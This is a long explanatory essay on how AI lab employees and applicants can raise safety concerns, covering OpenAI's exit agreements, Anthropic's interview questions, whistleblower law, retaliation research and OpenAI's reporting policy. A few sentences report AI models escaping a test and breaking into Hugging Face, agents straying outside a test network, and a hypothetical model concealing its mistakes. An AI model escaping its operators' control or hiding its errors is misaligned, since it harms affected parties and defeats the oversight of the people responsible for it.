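An applicant knows much less than an employee. She hasn't seen any test logs, and she can't tell whether the team she would join has ever delayed a launch. The company can also reject her without giving a reason, so she will probably never find out if a blunt remark in an interview ended her application. The best time to ask about contracts and policies is after she receives a written offer and before she signs it, when her position is strongest. By then several people have decided that they want her, and they would have to withdraw the offer openly. A candidate who thinks the company shouldn't be building its models at all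 should probably say so before both sides spend weeks on interviews.

### What the job advert leaves out

Remmelt Ellen objected to the 80,000 Hours job board partly because he expected visitors to go straight to a job and apply without reading the organisation's articles on lab work. He wanted the warning in the listing itself. In 2023 the lab jobs listed under AI safety included IT support at OpenAI and product management at Anthropic, which a newcomer could easily have mistaken for safety work.

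Raymond Arnold, who wrote the 2024 post calling for OpenAI to be removed from the job board, accepted that a few people might do good there. They would need to understand the company's internal politics and keep their own judgement under a lot of pressure. He thought such people usually heard about jobs through their contacts, so a public listing would mostly attract applicants who weren't prepared. He also thought an honest listing would mention that OpenAI had failed to keep its safety promises and that people had left because they felt they could achieve little.

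The manager of the job board replied that he had also lost confidence in OpenAI's priorities. He said the board recommended particular jobs and did not endorse employers, and he reworded its disclaimers after the argument. Critics doubted that any disclaimer could undo the impression that 80,000 Hours approved of a company whose jobs it advertised. One participant suggested surveying the board's visitors, which could settle that point.

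The two sides disagreed more deeply about how far to trust a job title. Arnold asked how 80,000 Hours would know if OpenAI were calling ordinary product research "alignment". The manager relied on the company's descriptions of its teams, which he didn't expect to be outright lies, and said he would reconsider if a team's published research stopped matching its description. That test is reasonable for a job board, but an applicant has to decide within weeks, and the research may take a year to appear.

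Warnings are easy for a job board to add and help the people who know least, so Ellen and Arnold made the stronger case on this point. Warnings that give specific facts would help more than general caution. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) lists three safety teams that OpenAI disbanded between May 2024 and February 2026: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. Mission Alignment lasted 16 months. On a typical four-year vesting schedule, someone who joined it on the first day would have owned a third of her shares when it closed. OpenAI later placed its remaining safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety, arguing that this would involve them earlier in decisions about models. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research department has less power to delay a product. An applicant who knew this history would ask whom her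 team reported to and what would happen to her if it closed.

### Anthropic's question about worthless shares

Anthropic asks candidates about a conflict between safety and money before it hires them. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* reported in August 2026 that every candidate has a "culture interview" with an employee nominated by the company. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said the company suggests questions to interviewers but does not fully script them, which could account for the difference. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

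The question about shares seems to be fairly new. Two former employees told Axios that it hadn't always been part of the process, and posts on Blind, a website where people discuss their employers anonymously, suggest that candidates heard it in 2025. By then, Dario Amodei had become rich on paper and, according to one source, had begun to wonder whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

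One writer on Blind said they had answered honestly that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good and stay ethical while building a business that could last. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," the writer added. This is an anonymous account of how an interviewer seemed to react, and it doesn't show that the writer lost a job because of the answer. The answer was sensible, since a person can be miserable about losing a fortune and still vote to give it up. A company that relies on its staff to report bad news should want people who admit to feelings their interviewer may not like.

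The question could backfire. Suppose that 40 of 100 candidates would accept the loss and 60 would not, but 30 of those 60 have learned to give the answer the interviewer hopes to hear. If the company hires everyone who gives that answer, 30 of its 70 new staff (about 43 per cent) will have misled it, and the 30 candidates it rejects will all have told the truth.

Better interviewing can improve this considerably. If follow-up questions expose 20 of the 30 pretenders, the company hires 50 people, only ten of whom misled it. Inventing a convincing, detailed moral dilemma is harder than claiming indifference to money. Anthropic does seem to ask follow-up questions. Exponent's *anthropic culture guide*, written for candidates, warns that interviewers may spend several minutes on a single question and often ask what candidates would do differently in hindsight.

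But candidates are preparing too, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Axios. IGotAnOffer, another interview-preparation company, tells readers not to simply echo Anthropic's manifestos, because the company expects critical thinking. This is good advice, though it also teaches people to rehearse a little disagreement. Anthropic tells candidates in *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* that it wants their actual experience and "how you think—not AI-generated responses", but it can't easily enforce this with well-coached candidates.

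A candidate with real doubts can raise them in the interview. She can also ask how the company handles conflicts between safety and revenue. Anthropic, for example, describes its mission as "the final arbiter in our decisions" on a careers page titled *Shape how AI meets the world*. She could ask for a recent decision in which the company put that mission ahead of revenue, and one in which it put revenue first. Anthropic can point to the government contracts it lost after refusing the US military unrestricted use of its technology, and to its limits on access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Axios noted that neither choice clearly cost the company money overall, since its app went to the top of the US charts after the military dispute.

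She could also ask what evidence would make the company stop, and who would make that decision. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that he thought pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, Fore reported. Since Anthropic has just asked her about worthless shares, she is entitled to answers.

### What to ask once there is an offer

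With an offer in hand, the candidate can ask about the terms that will matter if she later disagrees with her employer. Companies can revise their policies, so she should keep a dated copy of each one. These are the most useful subjects to cover:

| Subject | What to ask | What to get in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a concern | If I think a test is unsafe and my manager disagrees, who can overrule him, and how quickly? | The current reporting policy, and whether it covers dangers that break no law |
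| Leaving | What will you ask me to sign when I go? | The standard exit papers, and confirmation that I keep my vested shares whether or not I sign |
| Publishing | Who can block a paper, and for what reasons? | A time limit for review and a list of acceptable reasons, such as security |
| Refusing projects | May I decline work that mainly makes models more capable? | A description of the job, and what happens if the company closes or moves my team |
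| Outside evaluators | What may I tell METR or a government tester without asking first? | The kinds of information I may share, and the name of someone who can rule on doubtful cases |

OpenAI staff who learned from their exit papers that their vested shares were at stake had good reason to wish they had asked about the terms of leaving before their first day, though asking that early may feel awkward.

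A candidate shouldn't expect to negotiate much at Anthropic. A source told Axios that the company has a standard process for interviews and pay that doesn't include negotiations. The company might still agree to an unusual publication clause for someone it badly wanted, but such exceptions are hard to judge from outside because labs have no reason to advertise them. OpenAI dropped its exit terms in 2024, but it did so for staff in general after the terms became public, which is weak evidence that one recruit could have negotiated them away.

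A researcher will probably get further by asking the company to confirm an existing policy than by asking for an exception. A recruiter can forward a document in five minutes, whereas a special clause may need approval from lawyers. If the company promises something unusual, she should ask for it in the contract. Employment contracts often state that they replace all earlier promises, which could make an email from the hiring manager worthless. An employment lawyer can check this before she signs.

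Some of the most useful questions don't have a written answer. She could ask a future colleague to describe the last time someone on the team delayed a launch, and ask a former member the same thing. If nobody can remember one, the launches may all have been safe, so she should also ask what would have led the team to object. A vague reply from a recruiter means little, since recruiters often don't know. If the head of the team also refuses to discuss it after making her an offer, that is some evidence that he would respond badly to an employee's objection.

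### Telling a company why she turned it down

Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited many people who were attracted by some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. At a conference in 2024, he said that "after that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing, Fore reported.

Amodei is not a neutral source, since his recruits are telling rivals how good Anthropic is. But the mechanism is plausible, because a company can ignore an open letter more easily than five lost hires who all name the same missing safeguard. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought the effects were usually good, but noted that candidates who want to seem a good cultural fit at Anthropic may cite a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If they repeat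 this to a rival, the rival gets a false idea of what recruits care about.

Pay makes it harder to judge why researchers refuse to join a company. When Meta was making enormous offers to AI researchers in 2025, Amodei said that some of his employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", according to *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* in Mint. He attributed this to their belief in Anthropic's mission. They also held shares in a company whose value was rising quickly, so they may not have given up much by staying. If they refused to talk to Zuckerberg, Meta can't have learned much from them about what it would have needed to change.

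Mint also reported that the venture capital firm SignalFire found Anthropic was hiring engineers 2.68 times as fast as it was losing them. The ratio was 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have helped, but so may the popularity of its models among programmers. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that mission and culture count for more when the difference in pay isn't huge.

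A candidate who turns down an offer over a safety concern should name the concern, and mention the pay if it helps. She might write, "Your offer was higher, but I turned it down because you couldn't tell me who can stop a test when the safety team objects." She should send this to her would-be manager as well as the recruiter, because the recruiter might record only that she took another job. The same approach applies to Anthropic if a rival has the better practice.

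### Grants, fellowships and model access

Many safety researchers who never apply for a lab job still depend on a lab for grants, fellowships, free computing credits, or access to models that the public can't use. For example, The Next Web reported that OpenAI launched a Safety Fellowship in April 2026, inviting outside researchers to do independent safety work at the company.

A company's influence over these researchers depends on what it can take back. A grant that has already reached a university's bank account is fairly safe, but credits and model access may end overnight. Suppose a researcher is nine months into a year-long study of whether a model conceals its mistakes. She finds that it does, but needs three more months of access to rule out other explanations. Even if nobody threatens her, she may describe the result more gently or leave the company's name out of the title.

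Drug trials funded by manufacturers reach conclusions favourable to the product more often than independent trials do. A sponsor can cause this without inventing data, by comparing the drug with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Comparable evidence about AI safety research is scarce. The former OpenAI employee who described colleagues combing through papers for anything unflattering was talking about the company's own research, which it controls far more than outside research. The drug trials make it reasonable to suspect that company funding also affects outside safety research, but nobody can say by how much.

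A company can also shape the published research by choosing which proposals to fund. Suppose it receives 50 proposals and has money for ten. Five of the 50 would examine whether the company has kept its own safety commitments, and it funds none of them. The ten funded researchers can all truthfully say that the company never interfered with their work. Their testimony is useful, but it doesn't cover the proposals the company rejected.

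Researchers who refuse all help from the labs can't study questions that require unreleased models. A researcher who accepts help can reduce the risk of interference by agreeing on terms before she builds a project around the company's model. The agreement should let the company review a draft for a fixed period, such as 30 days, and ask her to remove security-sensitive details, but give it no power to veto the conclusions. It should also guarantee her access to the model until she has finished and checked the work. If she publishes her question and methods before she starts, readers will notice if the results never appear. She should name the company as a funder in anything she publishes.

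Even with good terms, a researcher who depends on annual grants from a company is in much the same position as a job applicant. Someone at the company decides each year whether to renew her funding, and may not have to explain a refusal. She can object more freely if another funder could keep her project going.

### The law before the first day

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who already have a job. Article 4(3) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which member states implement through their own laws, also covers people whose job has not yet begun if they learned of a breach "during the recruitment process or other pre-contractual negotiations".

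Suppose a security engineer has an interview in Paris, and the interviewer accidentally reveals that the company hid a leak of customers' personal data that the law required it to report. The company must provide an internal reporting channel for its workers and may open it to certain others, but Article 8 of the directive doesn't mention applicants among them. Article 10 allows her to report directly to the public authority, provided she has reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the directive covers it. A confidentiality agreement she signed for the interview can't take these rights away.

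If the company then withdrew her offer, she would have to show that she made the report and suffered a detriment. A court would then presume retaliation unless the company proved that it had a justified reason. The directive also forbids industry-wide blacklisting, which matters in a field with so few employers. It covers self-employed people and counts ending a contract for services early as retaliation, so it may help some researchers who work for a lab under contract.

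All of this depends on a breach of EU law in an area the directive covers, such as product safety, personal data or the security of information systems. Conduct that defeats the purpose of those rules also counts. If the interviewer had said only that nobody watched the company's agents at night, the engineer would need reasonable grounds to think this broke such a rule or defeated its purpose. A candidate who loses an offer because she told the interviewer that AI development is moving too fast has not reported a breach.

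British applicants have much less protection. In *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025), an unsuccessful applicant for two council jobs wrote to her MP about her interviews and about a charitable trust connected with one of the interviewers. She also complained to the council, which rejected the complaint and refused her an appeal. She claimed that it refused the appeal because she was a whistleblower. The Court of Appeal held that whistleblowing protection for workers did not cover her, and that Parliament was entitled to treat applicants differently. McCombie and Simpson (2025), the barristers who represented the council, explain that her claim also failed because it concerned the trust rather than her application.

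The ruling doesn't protect someone who blew the whistle at one lab and then applies to another in London. Outside the National Health Service, British whistleblowing law doesn't stop the second lab from rejecting her for having done so. In the United States, too, a company can generally reject an applicant for any reason that a specific law doesn't forbid, and such laws are unlikely to cover a candidate's opinion of the company's safety practices.

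Parliament made the exception for health service applicants after an inquiry found that hospitals' treatment of whistleblowers was putting patients at risk. The Court of Appeal accepted that Parliament could solve an urgent problem in one sector without changing the law for every other employer. A government that wanted AI researchers to be able to report a danger and still find work could use the same approach.

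## What objecting costs, and the fear of being left behind

An applicant who objects to a lab's work usually risks one job offer, but an employee can lose her pay, her shares, her reputation among colleagues, her access to the newest models, and sometimes her right to stay in the country. Contracts and court papers document some of these losses, but the evidence for others is mostly what employees say they have seen or fear. The best-documented case is OpenAI's threat to take away shares people had already earned, because the company put it in writing.

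### The OpenAI exit agreements

Until May 2024, a researcher who left OpenAI received papers that included a general release. By signing it, she gave up legal claims against the company and promised never to criticise it. Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. A researcher who refused to sign, or broke the promise after signing, could lose all her vested shares.

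OpenAI had asked people to sign lifelong agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said the threat to shares dated from 2019.

Emails and contracts published by Vox show that OpenAI pressed harder when people hesitated to sign. In two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review them, a company representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". When another employee consulted a lawyer and declined to sign, OpenAI warned him instead that he would be unable to take part in future share sales. Because OpenAI was still private, he might have kept shares worth millions on paper with no way to sell them. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested shares was "egregious and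 unusual".

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in spring 2024 without signing. In a forum discussion started by the user simeon_c, he estimated that the shares he was giving up made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Time put their value at about $2 million, which would have left the family with at most about $350,000. Kokotajlo wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he didn't yet know what he would say and wasn't sure the sacrifice was worth it. He was also still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he couldn't reveal the confidential facts behind any criticism he made.

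In the discussion, Simeon_c wanted funders of AI safety work to repay some of the money, partly to make it easier for the next person to refuse. Someone else thought a lawsuit would be a better use of the money, because a ruling against OpenAI would protect every former employee, including those who never heard about the fund.

Piper's article appeared on 17 May 2024, a few days after the leaders of the superalignment team resigned. Sam Altman apologised the next day. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision. On 22 May, Vox published company documents that made his account harder to believe. Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 that let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero at its discretion. Kwon had told staff that the team noticed the problem only about a month earlier,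 but had signed a letter that made keeping vested shares conditional on signing the release within 60 days.

A signature doesn't prove that Altman had read the clause. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, told a court that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov had inside knowledge of OpenAI, but by then he worked for Anthropic and so had a competitor's interest.

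OpenAI backed down on 23 May, telling former employees in a memo seen by CNBC that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

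Outsiders found this hard to check. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but only five had publicly reported their release. Piper replied that she was confident the release was widespread. She had heard from about half a dozen former employees she knew from her original reporting, and from many others since. One person who had left before the threat to shares began explained why so few had spoken. OpenAI had freed this person to criticise the company but not to mention the agreement, so they asked human resources for permission before saying anything. The small number of public statements was therefore poor evidence that most people were still under the agreement.

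OpenAI says nobody lost vested shares. If so, Kokotajlo accepted a risk that never materialised. But the threat had already led others to sign. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, said publicly that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", The Decoder reported, although he had no plans to criticise the company. A company needs no such threat over unvested shares, because employees give them up when they resign, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic.

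### Jobs, legal bills and visas

Several researchers have lost their jobs after raising concerns, but it is much harder to show that the concerns were the reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies.

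Even employees who win in court may not recover what they lost. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who report dangers in AI, Lukasz Krupski faced surveillance and sanctions after he raised safety concerns at Tesla. He brought two legal cases and won both, receiving about £10,000 in compensation, but still could not find work.

Krupski is one of six named people in AIWI's collection of cases. Three of the six are known to have had legal support, which AIWI thinks is probably an undercount, but it doesn't give their legal costs. Some lawyers take such cases for free. OpenAI's old release made anyone who broke it liable for any resulting damage to the company, without limit. A former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR later received legal advice that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. This advice would have been useful before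 signing, but seven days is very little time to find a lawyer who can give it.

The risk of losing immigration status is the least documented of these. A foreign specialist on an H-1B visa, a common American work visa, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another employer to sponsor her, change her status or leave the country. A citizen with savings could take six months to look for the right job, so the two might run very different risks by making the same objection. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI researchers keep quiet for this reason.

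### Reputation, friendships and access

The former employee at METR said that fear of financial penalties under the exit agreement had never affected their decisions. They cared more about being known for keeping agreements, so that labs would trust them with confidential information, and an evaluator's work depends on that trust.

In the same comment, they described how a lab can informally punish a critic. It can become less interested in joint research, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against her, or make life harder for her colleagues. The last is especially effective because someone who would accept the consequences for herself may not be willing to inflict them on a friend. This is one well-placed person's account, and they named no incidents, but their work depended on good relations with the labs.

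Anyone who leaves a company loses access to its unreleased models and computing power. It is less clear whether companies also take these away to punish staff who raise concerns. Transformer reported that Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, said when he resigned that the team had been "struggling for compute". But the company may have preferred to spend the computing power on products.

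### Research on silence and retaliation

Most research on the social penalties for objecting comes from ordinary offices. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from part-time MBA classes, who worked in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they considered important, and only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. They most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor.

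Milliken and colleagues reported that the reason employees gave most often for keeping quiet was fear of being seen negatively, as a troublemaker for instance, and of damaging relationships they valued. A lab can promise never to dismiss anyone for raising a concern and still leave this fear untouched, because colleagues could still stop inviting that person to meetings.

The 85 per cent figure counts anyone who had ever kept quiet about something important, including people who usually spoke up, and 40 business students can't represent the whole workforce. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes later studies in which Morrison and two colleagues used a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. They found that feeling powerless was an important cause of silence. This result is a better guide to what might happen at an AI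 lab because it doesn't depend on a single small group.

Employees who expose serious wrongdoing seem to suffer much more than awkwardness. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied the 216 reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought fewer than a fifth of them to light. Of the employees whose names were known, 82 per cent said the company had fired them, pressured them into resigning or significantly changed their responsibilities.

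The 82 per cent figure doesn't measure an AI researcher's chance of losing her job if she complains about a test. The study covered frauds that became public, so it missed employees who told a manager, saw the problem fixed and stayed. It also relied on the employees' own accounts of what happened to them. And a manager accused of fraud may face prison, which gives him a stronger motive to retaliate than a manager who approved a risky test.

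Other differences make the AI researcher's position worse. The danger she reports may break no law, and she works in a field with few employers, whose senior staff often know one another. But her skills are scarce, and a rival company may be eager to hire her. The findings about reputation and powerlessness probably apply to AI labs fairly well, because they concern how people behave around a boss. The retaliation figure is better evidence that exposing a problem publicly can harm the person who does it than of how often an AI company would punish someone.

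### What AI company staff have told researchers

AIWI claims that many AI company employees don't know about, understand or trust their employers' whistleblowing policies. Its campaign page *AI Companies*, which asks labs to publish these policies, cites an anonymous survey and interviews with current and former insiders. AIWI says the interviews showed that "a large share" of insiders did not know about or understand their company's system. It doesn't say how many people it surveyed or interviewed, how it found them, or what percentage gave each answer.

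One person in the survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the company's procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using an official channel, and thought dismissal less likely. A former insider also told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if someone took part in training on how to report a concern. If so, an employee who took the training just to understand the policy would reveal her interest to the manager she might need to report.

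These accounts fit the research on ordinary offices and show that some insiders distrust the system, but they can't show how common that distrust is. AIWI campaigns on the subject and probably hears more from people who are already worried than from those who trust their managers. The labs could produce better figures by paying an independent organisation to survey all their staff anonymously and publishing the results with the response rate.

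### Objectors who found other work

Many well-known researchers who left OpenAI with safety concerns have done very well. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark founded Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who left around the same time, later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning. Three of the six named people in AIWI's collection founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account, and another still works for the company where they raised concerns.

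This is evidence against the idea that an objection ends a career, at least for senior people whose work others already know. But people hear far more often about those who succeed than about those who don't. Suppose 30 researchers lose their jobs after objecting. Ten are well known, and nine of them find good positions. Of the other 20, eight do. A journalist who follows only the well-known ten will report a success rate of 90 per cent, but the rate for all 30 is about 57 per cent.

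AIWI chose its 22 published cases, six of them named, from more than 70 it had reviewed. Of those six people, only Kokotajlo came from a company whose main business is frontier AI. In August 2024, he estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term risks had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Learning how objecting affects a career would require following everyone in a group like that, including people who left quietly, and comparing those who had objected with those who hadn't.

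### A researcher who fears losing her place

A researcher may keep quiet because she thinks the most important work happens at a few companies, on models nobody else can use. If she loses her place, her knowledge will soon be out of date and somebody less careful may replace her. So she decides to wait until she is senior enough for people to listen, which can feel responsible as well as safe.

This is a good reason to wait only if speaking now would seriously threaten her position, waiting would make her more persuasive, and the danger can still be prevented later. Suppose she has a 20 per cent chance of changing her manager's mind today and would have a 50 per cent chance after two years and a promotion. Waiting could be sensible if she objects to how the company chooses its outside evaluators, but not if she objects to a test that starts on Thursday, because in two years it will be too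 late to stop it.

Money makes the fear worse for people who expect AI to replace most human work soon, because they may see their shares as a last chance at financial security. One person on LessWrong thought this was a mistake, since superhuman AI would either kill everyone or create a world in which earlier wealth hardly mattered. Others replied that people reasonably care about their families in the meantime, may not trust a future society to share its wealth, or may want to donate the money to AI safety. These are reasons to value the shares, but someone who plans to donate them should ask whether the donation would do more good than raising her concerns.

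The fear of being left behind is most realistic for a junior researcher with a visa, few savings and no published work. A well-known scientist with several job offers has much less reason to worry, and the junior researcher may be waiting for someone like that to speak first.

### A company that fears its rivals

Managers can answer a safety objection by saying that a competitor will overtake the company if it slows down. This is a serious argument if the competitor is close behind and less careful, and if the safety measure would take long enough to matter. Suppose a lab is 13 weeks ahead and its safety team asks for a two-week delay to improve the monitoring of a test. The lab would still be 11 weeks ahead, but six such delays in a year would use up 12 of the 13 weeks if its rival never paused. A manager who approves each delay because it is small could lose most of the lead.

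If someone objects that a safety measure would let a rival catch up, the researcher can ask which rival he means, how far behind it is and how many weeks her proposal would delay the company. If he can't answer, he may be using the race as a general excuse. Many useful measures take hours, and some prevent failures that would cause a longer delay than the measures themselves.

A good reason to move quickly doesn't justify staying silent about safety concerns. A report to the board gives rivals no advantage, and directors need to know the risk to decide whether the race is worth it. Public criticism is harder to defend on these grounds, because it could make a lab that tolerates dissent look more dangerous than one that punishes it, and customers may move to a competitor whose staff are too frightened to criticise it. Researchers can reduce this problem by speaking together across several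 companies.

### A country that fears China

People also make this argument about countries. The Irish Times reported that Chinese start-ups had produced competitive models, which raised the possibility that American companies would fall behind if they slowed down. An employee who hears this may feel that her objection would help a foreign government as well as a commercial rival.

The argument justifies her silence only if China is close enough for the delay to matter and unwilling to slow down in return, and if falling behind would be worse than the danger she wants to report. People who fear an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI have a serious reason to care about the last point, and the results of one test can't settle it. But most objections inside a lab don't require the country to give up its lead. If a researcher asks for someone to read the overnight alerts, that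 takes some staff time, and a report that three agents strayed outside a test network doesn't help a Chinese engineer build a better model.

A Chinese researcher could use the same reasoning about the United States. If researchers in both countries keep quiet for this reason, both governments will race knowing less about what could go wrong. Failures can also hurt the country that is ahead. When OpenAI's models escaped from their test in July 2026, they broke into Hugging Face, which is headquartered in New York.

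The national argument is weakest as a reason not to tell a trusted official that a model has escaped its operators' control. If the model is important to national security, the government has more reason to want that report.

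## The companies' own reporting channels

All the largest AI companies say they have a procedure for staff to report wrongdoing or danger, but few publish it. The most detailed public one is the 13-page Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) issued on 12 January. A researcher there can use it to work out what would probably happen to a complaint about a badly monitored test, and where the complaint might stop.

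### A complaint's path through OpenAI

OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. An appendix extends it to former employees and job applicants in the European Union, where the law requires this.

The next step depends on how the company classifies the complaint. Misconduct is a breach of the law or of OpenAI's policies, or a danger to workplace health and safety. An "AI Safety Concern" is any good-faith concern that the company's technology "could pose a risk of harm to our customers, third parties or society", and the researcher doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule. OpenAI's examples include "weaknesses in data governance, monitoring, or rollout safety protocols", so the badly monitored test clearly qualifies.

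| | Misconduct | AI Safety Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to take it | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, Security or the anonymous Integrity Line | Ordinary discussion at work, or Compliance or the Integrity Line if that fails or feels uncomfortable |
| Who examines it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance staff, with experts on the subject |
| What they try to establish | Whether someone broke the law or a policy | Whether the right people made the decision with enough information |
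| When the reporter hears back | Acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days, as a rule | When the review ends, with no stated deadline |
| Who else may learn of it | The manager who decides on discipline, and sometimes the board's Audit Committee | Senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

Some complaints could count as either misconduct or a safety concern. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as a safety concern. If the researcher knows that her manager deliberately ignored a company rule requiring monitoring, she should name the rule and ask for a misconduct investigation. Otherwise she may get only a review, which OpenAI says is "not considered a formal investigation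 in nature".

She can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which takes written and spoken reports. OpenAI tells staff that "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity", and Compliance can send her questions through the line without learning her name. But the content of her report may still identify her. If only four people saw the overnight logs, her manager could probably guess which of them complained. She could leave out identifying details, though OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague.

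If Compliance accepts that nobody watches the test overnight, the reviewers ask whether "the right decision makers" acted on "sufficient information", but they don't have to decide whether the monitoring is good enough. They may refer the matter to the board committee, or conclude that it was a business decision "made with appropriate stakeholder involvement" and take no further action.

This is defensible, because a compliance officer usually can't judge whether a technical risk is tolerable, and managers would spend much of their time defending ordinary decisions if every disagreement led to an investigation. The review could also catch a summary that left out bad results, but it does little for a researcher whose executives have read everything and decided to go ahead. OpenAI tells staff in that position that if a decision was well meant, well reasoned and properly debated, "disagreement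 alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

### What OpenAI promises the person who reports

OpenAI prohibits retaliation against anyone who reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. Its definition of retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, harassment and "a pattern of intentionally isolating you", which comes close to the subtle punishment that insiders told AIWI they feared. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a resentful manager could describe a lot of punishment that way.

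Under OpenAI's policy, staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without telling the company first. The authorities include Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the California attorney general, whose hotline OpenAI recommends for matters such as "potentially catastrophic safety issues". They don't include journalists, or evaluators such as METR. OpenAI lists media leaks and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that staff still could not reveal trade secrets except in a protected disclosure, and cited national security as the reason. The policy's European appendix recognises that the law sometimes protects people who go public, for example when they reasonably believe the danger is imminent.

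A researcher should read the wording closely, because OpenAI has described this protection more generously elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published companies' answers to its survey in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The institute asked whether they protected staff who went to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels failed. OpenAI chose the strongest answer, "broadly protected", but its note mentioned only government agencies. A researcher who read only the answer might speak to a journalist, believing she was protected, and lose her job.

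### What changed between the old policy and the new one

OpenAI first published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit agreements. In the three-page policy, OpenAI (2024) told staff that they had a responsibility to speak up about suspected misconduct. AIWI and a group of legal scholars and lawyers found seven main weaknesses in it. For instance, OpenAI gave a large role to its Legal team, whose duty is to protect the company, and didn't commit to telling whistleblowers anything about the outcome of their reports.

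AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive at any frontier lab. It finds that OpenAI has at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. Compliance now coordinates reports, AI safety has its own category, and the policy sets deadlines for replying. The praise for the deadlines is a little generous, since they appear under the misconduct heading, not the AI safety one. OpenAI also said it had already begun the revision when AIWI's findings arrived, so the changes can't all be credited to AIWI.

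Under OpenAI's policy, someone who disagrees with the outcome of a report has no stated way to appeal or to take the matter directly to the board's safety committee. AIWI couldn't tell how independent Compliance is from the executives whose decisions it may have to examine. Only in the European appendix does OpenAI promise to ask for consent before sharing the identity of the person who made a report. The policy also omits some requirements of a new California law, such as monthly updates during an investigation.

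The most serious gap may be that the policy does not clearly give an employee a promise she can enforce in court. American technology companies usually state in their contracts that employment is at will, whatever their handbooks promise. Unless a law protects her report, OpenAI's rule against retaliation may be only a statement of intent.

AIWI therefore advises people to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious, even internally. It says that three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 had first tried to raise the matter inside their companies, but that people who reported internally first account for 95 per cent of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented. Suppose that 75 of 100 whistleblowers complained internally first, and that 20 of the 100 suffered retaliation. If the 95 per cent figure held, 19 of those 20 would be among the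 75 who complained internally first and one among the other 25, giving retaliation rates of about 25 per cent and 4 per cent.

The real difference may be smaller, because the two figures describe different groups of people. Part of the difference also exists because a company can't punish someone for a report it never hears about. But the comparison suggests that researchers shouldn't assume internal reporting is safer just because it is more polite.

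### Anthropic's narrower policy

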